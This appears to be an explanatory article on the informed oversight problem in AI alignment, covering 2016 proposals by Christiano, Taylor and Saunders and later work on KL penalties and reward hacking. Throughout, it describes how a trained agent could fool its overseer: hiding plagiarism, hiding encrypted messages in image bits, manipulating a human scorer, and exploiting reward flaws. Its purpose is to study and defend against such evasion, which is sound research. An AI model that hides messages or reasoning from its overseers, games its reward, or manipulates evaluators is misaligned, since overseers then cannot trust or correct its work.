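# Jessica Taylor on the informed oversight problem

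## The problem Christiano and Taylor set out in early 2016

Informed oversight is a problem in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as their users intend. It arises when a person or machine trains an AI system by scoring its actions. The system may have information about its work that the scorer lacks, and the scores can then reward bad work as much as good. Paul Christiano named the problem in early 2016, and Jessica Taylor developed some of its clearest examples in the same months.

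Christiano was then a doctoral student in learning theory, the mathematics of what algorithms can learn from data. Introducing him on a podcast, Daniel Filan (2021) said he graduated in 2017 and then did alignment research at OpenAI. Taylor was a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of very capable AI, and had two computer science degrees from Stanford, according to Taylor's profile, *Jessica Taylor*.

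Christiano and Taylor were both thinking about reinforcement learning, or training by reward. The system acts, the action receives a numerical reward, and the training algorithm makes actions that earned higher rewards more likely. In a video game, the reward can be the game's score. No simple formula scores a novel or a research plan, so a judge has to provide the reward for work like that.

In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016) describe Christiano's proposal for "approval-directed agents", which take the actions an overseer would rate highly if given time to consider them. The advantage is that nobody has to write down a complete goal for the system, but its behavior then depends entirely on the overseer's ratings.

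ALBA, the training scheme Christiano was developing in 2016, depends on them even more. A human first oversees the training of a system weaker than a human. Once that system is trustworthy, one amplifies it, for instance by letting it think for longer, which makes it slower but more capable. The amplified system then oversees the training of the next agent, and the cycle repeats. In *Current thoughts on Paul Christano’s research agenda*, written in 2017, Taylor lists informed oversight as one of three things ALBA needs. The others are a working method of amplification and "red teams", which look for situations where an agent misbehaves. If oversight fails in one round, the badly trained agent supervises the next round.

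### The set-up

In the formal version, an agent A receives an input x and produces an output y. An overseer B looks at x and y and returns a number, B(y), which becomes A's reward. Training searches for a version of A that earns high rewards. B can only estimate U(y), the true value of the output by the user's standards. William Saunders, in *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*, restates the goal as an agent that maximises U "to the best of A's ability". B therefore only has to ensure that when A tries its best to earn a high reward, it also tries its best to do good work, even if that work is imperfect.

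Christiano and Taylor both assumed that the overseer, B, is aligned, meaning that it sincerely tries to score by U, and that it is more capable than A. This differs from the common description of AI oversight, in which a human tries to judge a system cleverer than any human.

The assumption is reasonable in ALBA because the overseer is always an amplified version of an agent from the previous round, so it can stay ahead of each new agent as long as that agent is only modestly more capable than the last. The problem is harder without this advantage. A weaker B still lacks whatever A learned while producing y, and may also fail to understand y even when given all the facts. An example that defeats a strong overseer therefore also defeats a weak one, but a method that helps a strong overseer may not help a weak one.

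### Why a smarter overseer looks like enough

Suppose A is considering an output and estimates its true value, U, at 0.7. B is smarter than A and is also trying to estimate U, so A has no particular reason to expect B's score to be higher or lower than 0.7. A's best guess at B's score should match its best guess at U, and an agent that tries to get a high score will end up trying to produce output with a high U.

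The exact condition appears in a short article on Arbital, a website for collaborative explanations of technical subjects. There jessicat (2016), in *Informed oversight*, requires B(y) to be an "efficient" estimate of U(y) relative to A. Roughly, A must be unable to predict any error in B's scores. In symbols, for every output y that A might choose,

E_A[B(y)] = E_A[U(y)],

where E_A is the average over everything A is unsure about. If the two sides agree for every y, then the y that maximises one maximises the other, and B has nothing to worry about. (The byline, last updated on 24 March 2016, gives only the handle. Taylor is very likely the person behind it: the name fits, and the article's cat-picture example turns up again in the agenda Taylor led that year.)

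B being smarter than A does not guarantee this condition, because "A may think thoughts B does not" while selecting y. B sees only the finished output. What A learned while producing it, such as which book it copied from, can be very hard to recover afterwards, and B's general intelligence does little to make up for not having observed the process.

Suppose A can produce a clean output worth 1 or a tainted output worth 0, and B cannot tell them apart. B estimates that 90% of outputs like these are clean, so it scores both at 0.9. That score is reasonable given B's evidence, but A knows it is wrong for each output. If B becomes suspicious and lowers the score to 0.5, it does so for both. A's incentive depends on the difference between the two scores, which stays at zero. If the tainted output is even slightly easier to make, training will favour it.

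### The oracle model

Christiano also used a toy model to quantify the difficulty. Both players can query an oracle O, a black box that returns a fixed but random-looking string for any string they give it. Neither can see inside O, so effort is measured by the number of queries. If the input x is 20 bits long and the output y is 200 bits long, then without shortcuts an honest answer takes about 2^20 queries, or roughly a million, by trial and error.

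However, A can take a shortcut by picking any string z, writing x after it twice, and returning y = O(zxx). This takes one query. B cannot distinguish the result from an honest answer, and the user does not want it.

If B were given the right z, it could detect the cheating with one query. Otherwise, B has to search for z. The string zxx is 200 bits long and the two copies of x take up 40 of them, so z has 160 bits and 2^160 possible values, about 10^48. Even if B can make 2^40 queries, a million times as many as an honest A needs, its chance of finding z is 2^40 divided by 2^160, or 2^-120, so B almost certainly can't tell whether A did the job.

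No fixed ratio between B's ability and A's is enough in general, either. Honest work takes about 2^|x| queries and exposing the cheat takes 2^(|y| − 2|x|), where |x| and |y| are the lengths of x and y in bits. Adding ten bits to the output y makes the cheat about a thousand times harder to expose without making honest work any harder.

A random oracle is a harsh setting for an overseer because it has no structure to exploit, which leaves B with only brute force, whereas a real plagiarist or saboteur may leave clues. The model still shows what B is missing. With a log of A's queries, B could easily catch A by finding the string zxx. The problem is about *informed* oversight because B needs part of A's history rather than more cleverness.

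Saunders found a way to deter this cheat within the model. B draws a single z at random, tests it, and fines A if it matches. The chance of a match is 2^-160, so to make A's expected reward from the cheat negative, the fine must be more than 2^160 times whatever A could gain by cheating. This works for an agent that correctly models the rules of its own reward, and Saunders assumes at the outset that A is such an agent. But an agent that learns only from rewards it has received would in practice never encounter the fine.

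### Plagiarism and hidden messages

Plagiarism is the most down-to-earth example. In Christiano's version, A has to write an original critical analysis drawing on a library so large that B can consult only a small fraction of it when scoring. If A copied the whole analysis from one book, A would know which book it was, but B would have to find it.

Taylor and colleagues give the example of a system that writes novels and might be much less intelligent than the human who judges it. The system could still copy a novel and evade a text search by rewriting the text with a simple scheme, which takes very little skill and no cryptography. A reader with both books side by side would spot the copying at once.

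The fines that Saunders proposed are meant to deter copying, but they would also deter writing about anything important. An agent that has not read the whole library cannot be sure that its honest essay doesn't happen to resemble some book in it. Saunders points out that the agent would then rather analyse an obscure blog post than Shakespeare, because so many people have written about Shakespeare that an accidental match is more likely.

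The clearest example used in the field is steganography, the hiding of messages in data that looks ordinary to anyone without the key. A draws pictures of cats for a user who wants no secret messages in them. Each pixel in a digital image is a set of numbers, and changing the last binary digit of one of these numbers alters the colour too little for anyone to see. A picture of a thousand by a thousand pixels, with three colour values each, has three million of these digits, enough to store a short novel.

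Taylor and colleagues add a third party, C, to receive the messages. C publishes a public key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message to C, and keeps the private key that decrypts it. A encrypts a message and writes the result into the last digits. In an honest picture those digits would be uniformly random, and well-encrypted text looks uniformly random too. Although B knows the public key and is smarter than A, it has no effective way to tell the two kinds of picture apart. jessicat concludes that B has to give all cat pictures the same score, which either fails to reward honest pictures or also rewards those with hidden messages.

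B could block this channel by overwriting the last digits with random ones. But A could then move the message to the angle of the whiskers or the pattern of the fur, and B would need to have anticipated that. Taylor and colleagues care less about any single example than about the general problem that a system can depart from the intended behaviour in many ways that are hard to detect.

Taylor and colleagues present the cat picture example as somewhat less plausible than plagiarism and useful mainly for its clarity. It has become more plausible since then, as researchers have found early signs that large language models can hide messages in normal-looking text. The 2016 argument doesn't depend on it, though, because plagiarism makes the same point and is something any student could do.

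### When A can prove its answer good, and when it cannot

The Arbital article gives four examples, of which the cat pictures are one. Another is about Sudoku. A solves a puzzle and hands over only some of the filled-in squares, and the user values a partial answer that fits some solution of the whole puzzle. B can solve the puzzle as well. But B's solutions will mostly differ from A's, so they do not settle whether A's squares can be completed. (The example needs a large grid with many solutions. A newspaper Sudoku has just one, and B could find it and compare.)

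The remaining two use a one-way function, which is easy to compute but infeasible to invert. The article suggests SHA-256, again called O here, a standard function that turns any input into a string of 256 bits. In the "must match" version, the user values any string y that O produces from an input beginning with three ones, so y = O(111x) for some x. A can easily make such a string by choosing an x and computing O(111x), but B, given only y, sees 256 random-looking bits.

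The "must avoid" version reverses the requirement, so y must *not* equal O(111x) for any short x. A's intended strategy is to flip 256 coins, which nearly always succeeds. If "short" means up to 100 bits, about 2^101 of the 2^256 possible strings are forbidden, so a random y has a probability of around 2^-155 of being one of them. But a y that A deliberately computed from a short x looks just as random as the coin flips.

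A commenter on Arbital's *Informed oversight* noticed that these examples fall into two groups. With the Sudoku and the "must match" string, A can justify its answer. With the cat pictures and the "must avoid" string, a short proof can show that an output is bad but not that it is good. The plagiarism example and the oracle model belong in the second group.

| Example | What makes y good | What A could reveal | What B then knows |
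|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Sudoku | some full solution contains it | the full solution | y is good |
| "Must match" string | it equals O(111x) for some x | x | y is good |
| "Must avoid" string | it equals O(111x) for no short x | a short x that produces it | y is bad |
| Cat picture | it hides no message | the message and the random numbers used to encrypt it | y is bad |
| Original essay | it copies no book in the library | the copied book | y is bad |
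| Oracle model | it equals O(zxx) for no z | z | y is bad |

The split arises because one example is enough to prove "some solution contains these squares", while "no short x produces this string" is a claim about every short x. One example can refute the second claim, but confirming it means checking every short x.

The difference matters a great deal to the overseer. In the Sudoku case, B can announce that an answer without a full solution attached scores zero. An A with a good answer will attach the solution to raise its reward, and B can check it quickly. It then hardly matters that B could not have found the solution alone. The same rule doesn't help B with the cat pictures, because an honest A has nothing to attach and a dishonest A would lose reward by revealing the message. Neither attaches anything, so B can't use the rule to tell them apart.

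The commenter added that realistic cases will have plenty of arguments on both sides, and that the open question was how to elicit the negative ones. The commenter warned that the obvious approach, rewarding A for damaging information, would produce actions "optimized to be info-rich" if this formed part of A's reward. Because A also chooses the action, it would have a reason to do things that give it something damaging to reveal. Much of the later work on training an agent to explain itself has to overcome this problem.

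jessicat considered two remedies and was satisfied with neither. B could look at A's thought process as well as at y, which would hand B everything A knows and restore the efficient estimate. It would also require B to understand how A's mind works, and the article asks for a solution that assumes little about A's mental architecture. The other remedy applies to the "must avoid" string. There B could reward A for generating y in a provably random way, so that A has no opportunity to build y from a short x. This doesn't seem to generalise to problems that look very different, because an essay or a research plan is not supposed to be random. Taylor's proposal of the same year to reward varied output starts from a related thought, that B might do better to score the whole spread of A's possible outputs than any single one.

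## Taylor's 2016 proposal to reward varied output

Taylor posted *Informed oversight through an entropy-maximization objective* on 5 March 2016. It starts from the observation that many different outputs can look equally good to B. An agent that only pursues a high score has no reason to prefer one of these outputs to another, so it may choose a bad one.

This would not matter if B's scores had a single peak, with one best output and lower scores for anything much different from it. Taylor wanted a general way to turn a problem with many best answers into a problem with one, and proposed changing what B scores. A submits a probability distribution over outputs instead of a single output, and earns extra reward for spreading its probability widely.

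### The objective and its optimum

Let d be A's distribution, so that d(y) is the probability that A produces the output y. The entropy of d measures how spread out it is:

H(d) = −Σ d(y) log d(y).

An agent that always produces the same output has zero entropy, while one that picks at random among 1,000 equally likely outputs has about 10 bits, which is about the number of coin flips needed to make that choice.

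Taylor also uses a base distribution f, which could be uniform or could come from some system that already behaves acceptably. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far d strays from f:

KL(d‖f) = Σ d(y) log(d(y)/f(y)).

It is zero when the two distributions match, and it grows as d puts more probability on outputs that are rare under f. If f is uniform, staying close to f is the same as having high entropy.

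A's new objective is its average score minus a charge for straying:

v(d) = E_d[B(y)] − γ·KL(d‖f),

where E_d is the average over outputs drawn from d, and γ is a positive number that sets the size of the charge. (The post prints the KL term with d and f swapped, but the expansion that follows it fits the order used here.)

To find the best d, suppose A moves a little probability from one output to another. At the optimum no such move can help, so an extra sliver of probability must be worth the same everywhere. This means that B(y) − γ log(d(y)/f(y)) has the same value for every y. Solving for d gives

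d*(y) = f(y)·exp(B(y)/γ) / Z,

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Taylor argued that this optimum is the only one because v is strongly concave, meaning that its graph curves downward everywhere and can have just one peak. There is also a short proof in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026), which rewrites the objective as

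v(d) = γ log Z − γ·KL(d‖d*).

A cannot affect the first term, and the second is zero only when d equals d*. Any other distribution falls short by γ times its divergence from d*.

At the optimum, f and B's scores fix every probability, so A has nothing left to decide. This makes the idea attractive for a case like the cat pictures, where A has to choose particular digits to send a hidden message. An agent that really sampled from d* could not choose them.

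But the formula does not help separate good outputs from bad ones with the same score. If B gives two outputs equal scores, the ratio of their probabilities is the same under d* as under f.

### A worked example

Suppose there are 1,000 possible outputs, f is uniform and γ = 0.1. B gives a score of 1 to ten good outputs and to one bad output that looks just like them. The other 989 are obviously worthless and score 0. An output that scores 1 is then e^10 (about 22,000) times as likely as one that scores 0.

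| Outputs that score 1 | γ | Good | Bad | Worthless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 good, 1 bad | 0.1 | 90.5% | 9.1% | 0.4% |
| 10 good, 90 bad | 0.1 | 10.0% | 90.0% | 0.04% |
| 10 good, 1 bad | 1 | 2.7% | 0.3% | 97.1% |

In the first row, an ordinary score-maximiser could produce the bad output every time without lowering its score. Under Taylor's objective, that strategy scores 0.31 and the optimum scores 0.55, so A has an incentive to vary its output. It still produces the bad output about one time in eleven.

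In the third row, γ is too high, and A imitates f so closely that it hardly does the task. Lowering γ fixes this but also weakens the incentive to vary outputs, because the penalty for settling on one of N equally good-looking outputs is roughly γ log N. With eleven such outputs, the penalty is 0.24 at γ = 0.1 and 0.024 at γ = 0.01.

Taylor was unsure whether there is always a value of γ low enough to reward good work and high enough to single out one solution. Even if there is, A might find a bad strategy that comes close to the optimum, and the incentive to avoid it might be too weak to matter.

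### Q-learning and quantilization

Taylor thought that standard algorithms could maximise v, although this looks harder than maximising B's score because A has to be able to produce all the good outputs rather than just one. The f term depends only on y, so A can count it as part of the score, which leaves an ordinary score plus a bonus for entropy.

Taylor's illustration is Q-learning, a method in which the agent learns a number Q(s, a) for each situation s and action a. The number estimates the total reward that follows from taking that action, including later rewards. An ordinary Q-learner takes the action with the highest Q. In Taylor's version, the agent chooses a distribution d over actions to maximise

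H(d) + E_d[Q(s, a)],

draws its action at random from d, and receives H(d) on top of its normal reward. With the bonus in the reward, the learned Q values also account for how varied the agent can be later on. The solution gives each action a probability proportional to e^Q(s, a). Two actions with Q values of 2 and 1 get 73% and 27%, and two tied actions get half each.

Taylor also compared the scheme with quantilization, another way of limiting how hard an agent optimises. A quantilizer takes the outputs that B ranks in the top few per cent and picks one at random, with probability proportional to f. Both methods are a compromise between imitating f and maximising the score, and Taylor said only that their mathematics differs somewhat.

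The difference matters when B badly overrates an output. Suppose that in the first row of the table B mistakenly gives one worthless output a score of 3. A quantilizer that draws from the top twelve outputs picks that output one time in twelve. Taylor's formula makes it e^20 (nearly 500 million) times as likely as an output that scores 1, so A produces almost nothing else.

### Christiano's objections

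Christiano liked the idea of adding constraints but pointed out that a real agent has limited computing power and will not find the optimum, so the question is what A does when it maximises v imperfectly. In the oracle model, he expected that A might just return the cheat O(zxx) for a random z.

There are 2^200 possible outputs, and about one in 2^20 is an honest answer, so an agent that chose evenly among all the honest answers would have about 180 bits of entropy. A cheating agent can vary only z, which has 160 bits, so its entropy is at most 160 bits. An honest agent can therefore earn the larger bonus, although cheating takes far less work.

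Christiano soon added that reaching the optimum might not help either. The scheme works if bad solutions are rare among those that score well, but they may be common. A good plan can be tightly constrained, while a plan with a subtle bug in one step leaves a lot of freedom in the other steps.

The second row of the table is a case like this, where the objective rewards an agent more for giving bad outputs than good ones. An agent that spreads its choices over only the 90 bad outputs earns 0.76, while one that sticks to the ten good outputs earns 0.54. Taylor agreed with the objection, noting that the method can single out one distribution over solutions, but somebody still has to set up the problem so that this distribution is desirable.

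Christiano thought the most fundamental difficulty was measuring entropy during training, because B sees samples from d but not their probabilities. One could train a second model to estimate d(y) and reward A for outputs to which this model assigns low probability. In the oracle model, this fails for the same reason that B fails. The cheats come from a set at least 2^20 times smaller than the set of honest answers, but they look like random strings to anyone who doesn't know z. The second model therefore assigns them the same probabilities as honest answers, and A gets the full bonus for cheating.

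### Sampling that keeps a record

Taylor replied that A could write the string one bit at a time and output its probabilities as it does. A outputs the probability that the first bit is a 1, and the training system draws the bit at random with that probability. A is given the result, outputs a probability for the second bit, and so on to the end. The probability of the whole string is the product of the probabilities of its bits, so no second model has to estimate it.

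An agent that privately picks a z and computes O(zxx) already knows every bit it will write, so it can only state probabilities of 0 or 1, and its measured entropy is zero. Unfortunately, the same is true of an honest agent that found its answer by trial and error. Taylor acknowledged that writing bit by bit might be difficult and sketched a more flexible alternative.

In this version, A builds its distribution from steps that a computer can run backwards. A may flip a biased coin, apply a function that has an inverse, or draw a new sample that depends on an earlier one, as long as it keeps the earlier one. The program never discards information, so a computer can trace any result back to the coin flips that produced it and calculate the result's probability.

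Christiano answered that most computations leave behind intermediate results, or "garbage". If A must finish without any garbage, its entire computation has to be recoverable from y alone, which may rule out the hard cases of informed oversight. If A is allowed to keep its garbage, the calculation gives the entropy of the output and the garbage together, and A can inflate that figure arbitrarily by adding random data.

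Taylor's fix was to subtract the length of the garbage, in bits, from the estimate of A's entropy. An agent that adds 50 random bits gains 50 bits of entropy and loses 50, so adding garbage no longer helps. The subtraction also keeps the estimate from exceeding the true entropy of the output, because garbage can't add more entropy than its own length.

The net figure can fall far below the entropy of A's output, though, as Christiano noticed in the case of one-way functions. In the "must match" string example, an honest A picks a random x of, say, 100 bits and returns y = O(111x). The program has to keep x to make this step reversible, since x can't feasibly be recovered from y. But x already determines y, so the two together have just 100 bits of entropy, and the proposal subtracts 100 bits for keeping x. The net figure is zero, the same as for an agent that always returns one fixed string.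 Taylor conceded that the approach would not work for the one-way-function example.

The same accounting works better on the "must avoid" string. An honest agent flips 256 coins and gets credit for 256 bits, while an agent that computes its string from a random short x gets no net credit. Reversible sampling penalises every use of a one-way function, so it helps the overseer only when honest work doesn't need one. Taylor also suggested building such programs from autoencoders, neural networks that compress data and then reconstruct it, but doubted that the reconstructions would be accurate enough.

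### The same objective in later training methods

Objectives of this form are now common in reinforcement learning, usually for other reasons. The KL term makes an agent explore when f is uniform, and keeps the new model close to f when f is a pretrained model. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes both uses and also supports Taylor's diagnosis: maximising average reward by itself pushes a system towards a single outcome, and the KL term only counteracts that pressure.

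The paper's alternative divides each reward by the probability of the outcome, which leads the system to produce outcomes in proportion to their rewards. In the first row of the table, this would eliminate the worthless outputs without tuning γ, but the bad output would still appear one time in eleven.

The formula most similar to Taylor's is used in reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of fine-tuning language models. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the language model is then trained to give answers that the reward model scores highly. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual objective as the learned reward minus β times the KL divergence from a reference model, often the language model before this stage of training. Here β corresponds to γ, and the penalty is included because the language model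 may otherwise exploit the reward model's errors.

Language models also write roughly as Taylor suggested, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, with a known probability for each. This makes the penalty easy to estimate from the probabilities the two models give each token. Christiano's garbage problem returns when a model reasons at length before answering, because the token probabilities then measure the variety of the reasoning and the answer together.

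Whether the penalty prevents exploitation depends on f, for the reason shown in the table. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on image generators, illustrates this with the ratio between the probabilities of two outputs at the optimum. If the reference model assigns them equal probability and the flawed reward ranks the worse one higher, the trained model will produce the worse one more often. The KL term limits this difference but cannot reverse the order.

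*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) reports training experiments in which an automatic checker supplied the reward and accepted some answers it shouldn't have. In one setting, training made these "hacks" rarer than they were among the base model's accepted answers. Raising the KL penalty to β = 0.3 eliminated this improvement and cut accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%. In another setting, the share of hacks reached 100% and accuracy fell to zero, so a pull back towards the base model's mix would have helped. The paper concludes that the penalty helps only when the base model's mix of accepted answers is better than the mix training would reach without it.

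Taylor's worry about γ has also held up. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes the same tradeoff, in which a strong penalty keeps the system at roughly the level of a mediocre reference model and a weak one lets it exploit the flaws in the reward.

A more drastic failure can occur when the reward occasionally takes extreme values. Kwa and colleagues named it "catastrophic Goodhart" in 2024. A system can put a tiny probability on outputs with enormous scores, raising its average score without limit while barely increasing the KL divergence. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) shows that a different measure, the Rényi divergence, limits this inflation for a broad class of such rewards. If the overseer only gives scores within a fixed range, the average can't rise without limit, but one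 large mistake can still dominate, as the score of 3 did above.

Some evidence also supports Christiano's remark that imperfect optimisation matters more than the optimum. In a technique called reference resets, the trainer periodically replaces f with the current model. Each round multiplies the probabilities by another factor of exp(B(y)/γ), so k rounds have the same optimum as one round with γ divided by k. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compared the two and found similar scores from the reward model, as the formula predicts, but significantly higher true reward with resets. Since the optimum is the same, the difference must come from the path that training takes.

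### Choosing what to vary

The alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute started from much the same diagnosis in *Unexploitable search* (2025). Many tasks, such as coding or research advice, have a large number of acceptable answers, and a misaligned system could pick the ones that serve some other purpose. The team saw that a maximum-entropy optimum would prevent this but expected that finding it would usually be intractable. Without reaching the optimum, a system can raise its entropy in ways that don't improve safety, such as varying the variable names in its code while leaving the same security hole in place.

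The team proposed a game between two models instead. Bob secretly picks a test for "evil" outputs, and Alice then produces an output. If it passes the test, Alice wins. If it fails, Bob can win by producing an output that scores about as well and passes. Alice's best defence is to avoid favouring any kind of output that Bob might test for. With unlimited computing power and yes-or-no rewards, the game leads to the same even spread of outputs as entropy maximisation. The hoped-for advantage is that Bob's tests could be short written prompts, which are more likely to describe a meaningful difference than a renaming of variables.

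The game does not solve the problem of dense bad solutions. The team assumes that every bad output has a good one near it with a similar score, and even then the argument only guarantees that at least half of Alice's outputs are good.

One commenter preferred to keep the KL penalty and find a better f. A human would take over partway through some of the AI's tasks and continue them as effectively and safely as possible. Another model would learn to imitate these continuations and serve as f. Careful people seldom plant bugs on purpose, so sabotage would be rare under f, and the ratio of good to bad outputs would start out favourable. A reply objected that this needs a continuing supply of capable humans and makes it hard for the system to exceed human ability.

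## The AAMLS agenda and the agent's report to its overseer

Imitating careful humans, as that commenter suggested, was already one of the eight research problems in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (AAMLS), which MIRI released in July 2016. Informed oversight was another. Taylor and colleagues chose the eight with the aim of giving AI systems the right objective and limiting the damage when the objective is slightly wrong. The other six are noticing when training data leaves a case ambiguous, learning goals about the world instead of about sensor readings, learning concepts that exclude odd borderline cases, avoiding side effects, stopping once a task is done well enough, and removing incentives to deceive operators or compete with them for resources.

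For informed oversight, Taylor and colleagues ask how to train a reinforcement learner to "take actions that aid an intelligent overseer, such as a human", in judging its performance. The question in the Arbital article was how B could score an output it knew too little about. Here, A should also learn to act in ways that B can judge.

The agenda closely links oversight to imitation. A plausible goal for a powerful AI system is to do what a trusted human would have done after thinking it over. But to imitate an engineer designing a new jet engine, a system may need a detailed psychological model of that engineer, which could be harder to learn than engineering. An approval-directed agent avoids this problem because the human only has to rate its work, but it depends on informed oversight to make the ratings accurate.

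Training a system to imitate humans doesn't fully avoid the problem either. In one method, a second system predicts whether a human or the imitator wrote each answer, and the imitator earns reward when its answer is mistaken for a human's. If the second system can judge grammar but not content, the imitator only learns to write grammatical answers.

### Costly feedback and transparency

A few weeks before AAMLS, Amodei and colleagues described a similar problem, "scalable oversight", in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. They were concerned that human feedback is hard to get in large amounts, so a system has to learn from a small amount of it. Taylor and colleagues were concerned with complex and potentially deceptive systems, where feedback can be misleading even if it is easy to get.

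The two problems overlap in the plagiarism example, because a large enough team of readers could search the whole library. They don't overlap in the cat picture example, because no budget for human raters would let B recognise a well-encrypted message in the last digits of an image.

Taylor and colleagues also reviewed methods for making AI systems more transparent, which could let an overseer judge the reasons for a decision as well as the decision. Some methods treat the system as a black box. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, for instance, fitted a simple model around a single classification to show which input features mattered most. Other researchers built models simple enough for a person to read in full, such as short lists of rules for medical predictions.

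Some of this work came close to having an agent report to its overseer. Thomaz and Breazeal showed human trainers the actions a learning agent was most likely to take next, and the agent learned faster. Li and colleagues tried similar techniques on an agent trained by human approval, with mixed results.

Taylor and colleagues considered transparency a good first step, but none of these methods dealt with a highly capable system that might manipulate or work around its supervisors. It was unclear whether the black-box methods would scale to such systems, or what kind of formal or statistical guarantee would justify trusting an overseer's assessment.

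### An action and a report

The main proposal in the agenda comes from Christiano. The agent produces an action together with a report to help the overseer evaluate it. If the action is a story, the report could list the books the story refers to or copies from. Taylor and colleagues wanted the report to be as informative as possible, even when this keeps the action from scoring well.

The difficulty is in rewarding both. The obvious approach is to add them up, so that A maximises

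B + λ·Info,

where B is the overseer's score for the action after reading the report, Info measures how much the report tells the overseer that it could not have worked out alone, and λ sets how much Info counts.

Suppose B gives 0.6 to A's best original story and 0.9 to a story copied from a better writer, but 0 if it knows the story is copied. Each copied book that A names adds 1 to Info.

| What A does | B | Info | Total at λ = 0.01 | Total at λ = 0.1 |
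|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes an original story | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Copies a book and hides it | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Copies a book and names it | 0 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Stitches 20 books together and names them all | 0 | 20 | 0.2 | 2.0 |

When λ is below 0.045, A does best by copying a book and leaving it out of the report. Above 0.045, it does best by writing something as derivative as possible, so that it has many sources to list. Writing the original story isn't the best choice in either case.

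Adjusting the numbers does not help much. B can't tell a hidden copy from original work, so a hidden copy scores at least as well as an original story of the same apparent quality. If λ is high enough that A would rather name the book than hide it, A also scores better by copying a book and naming it than by writing an original story, which has no sources to disclose. Capping Info at 1 would stop A from combining twenty books, but A would still copy one.

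Christiano also tried giving the two outputs separate objectives, with B's score as the reward for the action and Info as the reward for the report. A then gains nothing by leaving a source out of the report or copying extra books to have more to list. But if B reads the report before scoring the action, A can still raise the action's score by making the report less informative in advance. For example, it could avoid recording which book it copied.

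Taylor and colleagues left open how to train a system to choose both an action that scores well given the report and a report that is informative given the action. They also left open what a report should look like. A list of books would expose plagiarism but not a hidden message. If a system can also misbehave in a third way that nobody has considered, it is unclear what kind of report would let the overseer catch all three.

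In the partial Sudoku and "must match" string examples, a report from A would settle whether its answer is good, because A can attach a proof that it is. In the other 2016 examples, a report would settle this only if A admitted that its answer was bad.

In those cases, B has to decide how much to trust a blank report. Suppose 90% of A's outputs are clean. If A confesses to 95% of the tainted ones, a blank report raises the probability that an output is clean to 99.4%. If A never confesses, the probability stays at 90%. So the report can help with the harder examples only if something makes A confess reliably.

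### Systems smarter than the overseer

Taylor presented the agenda at the EA Global conference in August 2016. *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, MIRI's written version of the talk, describes the goal as training "smarter-than-human" systems to perform large tasks, such as curing cancer, with humans helping to evaluate the plans. ALBA, by contrast, assumes that the overseer is always more capable than the agent.

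Taylor again used the example of a system that writes stories for a human to score, with real uses like cancer research in mind. Besides plagiarizing stories or hiding messages in them, a system much smarter than the human may manipulate or coerce the human into giving a bad story a high score.

Extra information is a much weaker remedy for manipulation. If B is smarter than A and lacks a fact, A can supply it and B can use it, but a smarter A can also choose which facts to supply and how to present them. A footnote in the written version raises the question of whether the report would have the same problems as the story, and refers readers to the recorded discussion after the talk.

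How much the agent's report helps its overseer depends on what the report contains. If the agent, A, names the book it copied, the overseer, B, can easily check. If A claims that its story is original, that claim is as hard to check as the story itself. A persuasive report also gives a manipulative system a second way, besides the story, to influence its score.

### Saunders's two follow-ups

William Saunders returned to the problem in May 2017 with two short proposals. The first, *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, addresses the tradeoff between B and Info. It suggests that the overseer score each action before reading its explanation, but draw on every explanation it has already read. The overseer would also reward an explanation only for new information.

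In the plagiarism example, A earns 0.9 the first time it copies a book, and then earns a bonus for explaining how. The explanation can no longer lower the score for that story, so any positive λ is enough to make A explain. The next time A tries the trick, B recognises it and gives both the story and the explanation a low reward. Each story is a separate episode in training, so A has no incentive to stay silent so that it can reuse the trick later. As B learns to recognise more tricks, honest work becomes A's best remaining option.

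This only works if explanations generalise. Naming one copied book protects B against that book, but the library may contain millions of others. Explaining how A rewrites books to evade a text search is more useful, because B can look for that kind of rewriting elsewhere. Similarly, if A explains that it hides messages in the last digits of cat pictures, B could overwrite those digits in every later picture.

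Saunders pointed out several weaknesses. Training would be difficult because each type of explanation earns a reward only once. A may also be able to carry out a deception well before it can explain it, and until it can, the overseer could not tell that anything was wrong. Deceptions that A cannot explain in a general way would remain. Saunders reported no experiments, so it is unknown how serious these problems are in practice.

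The second proposal was for an experiment. In *Proposal for an Implementable Toy Model of Informed Oversight*, Saunders describes an agent that has to remove a sensitive fact from some data while changing the data as little as possible. For instance, it might alter job applications so that nobody can infer the applicants' ages. The overseer receives a batch of altered data with the sensitive fact revealed for half of it, and tries to predict the fact for the other half. The agent earns more reward when the overseer predicts wrongly.

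However, the agent's second objective is to keep the fact hidden in the altered data where its own neural network can recover it. That network also serves as an explanation, because an overseer with a copy can run it and measure how much the agent has concealed. Saunders would also let the agent choose how much random noise to add to the copy's parameters, so that researchers can measure the agent's honesty as a number.

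Saunders expected the agent to find an encoding that it could read easily but the overseer could not, although this might depend on the weights of the two objectives. The proposal reports no test of this prediction. A positive result would have shown the problem arising in a trained system rather than a thought experiment. It would have been less informative about reports in general, because a copied network can show how much information an agent has hidden but not how the agent hid it.

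### When honesty costs the model reward

Large language models now provide evidence on both ways of rewarding a report. Many write out their reasoning before they answer. This text can serve as a report to an overseer, though it isn't one, because when a model plans to cheat, the text often includes the plan. Cheating here usually means reward hacking, which is exploiting a flaw in the grading instead of doing the task.

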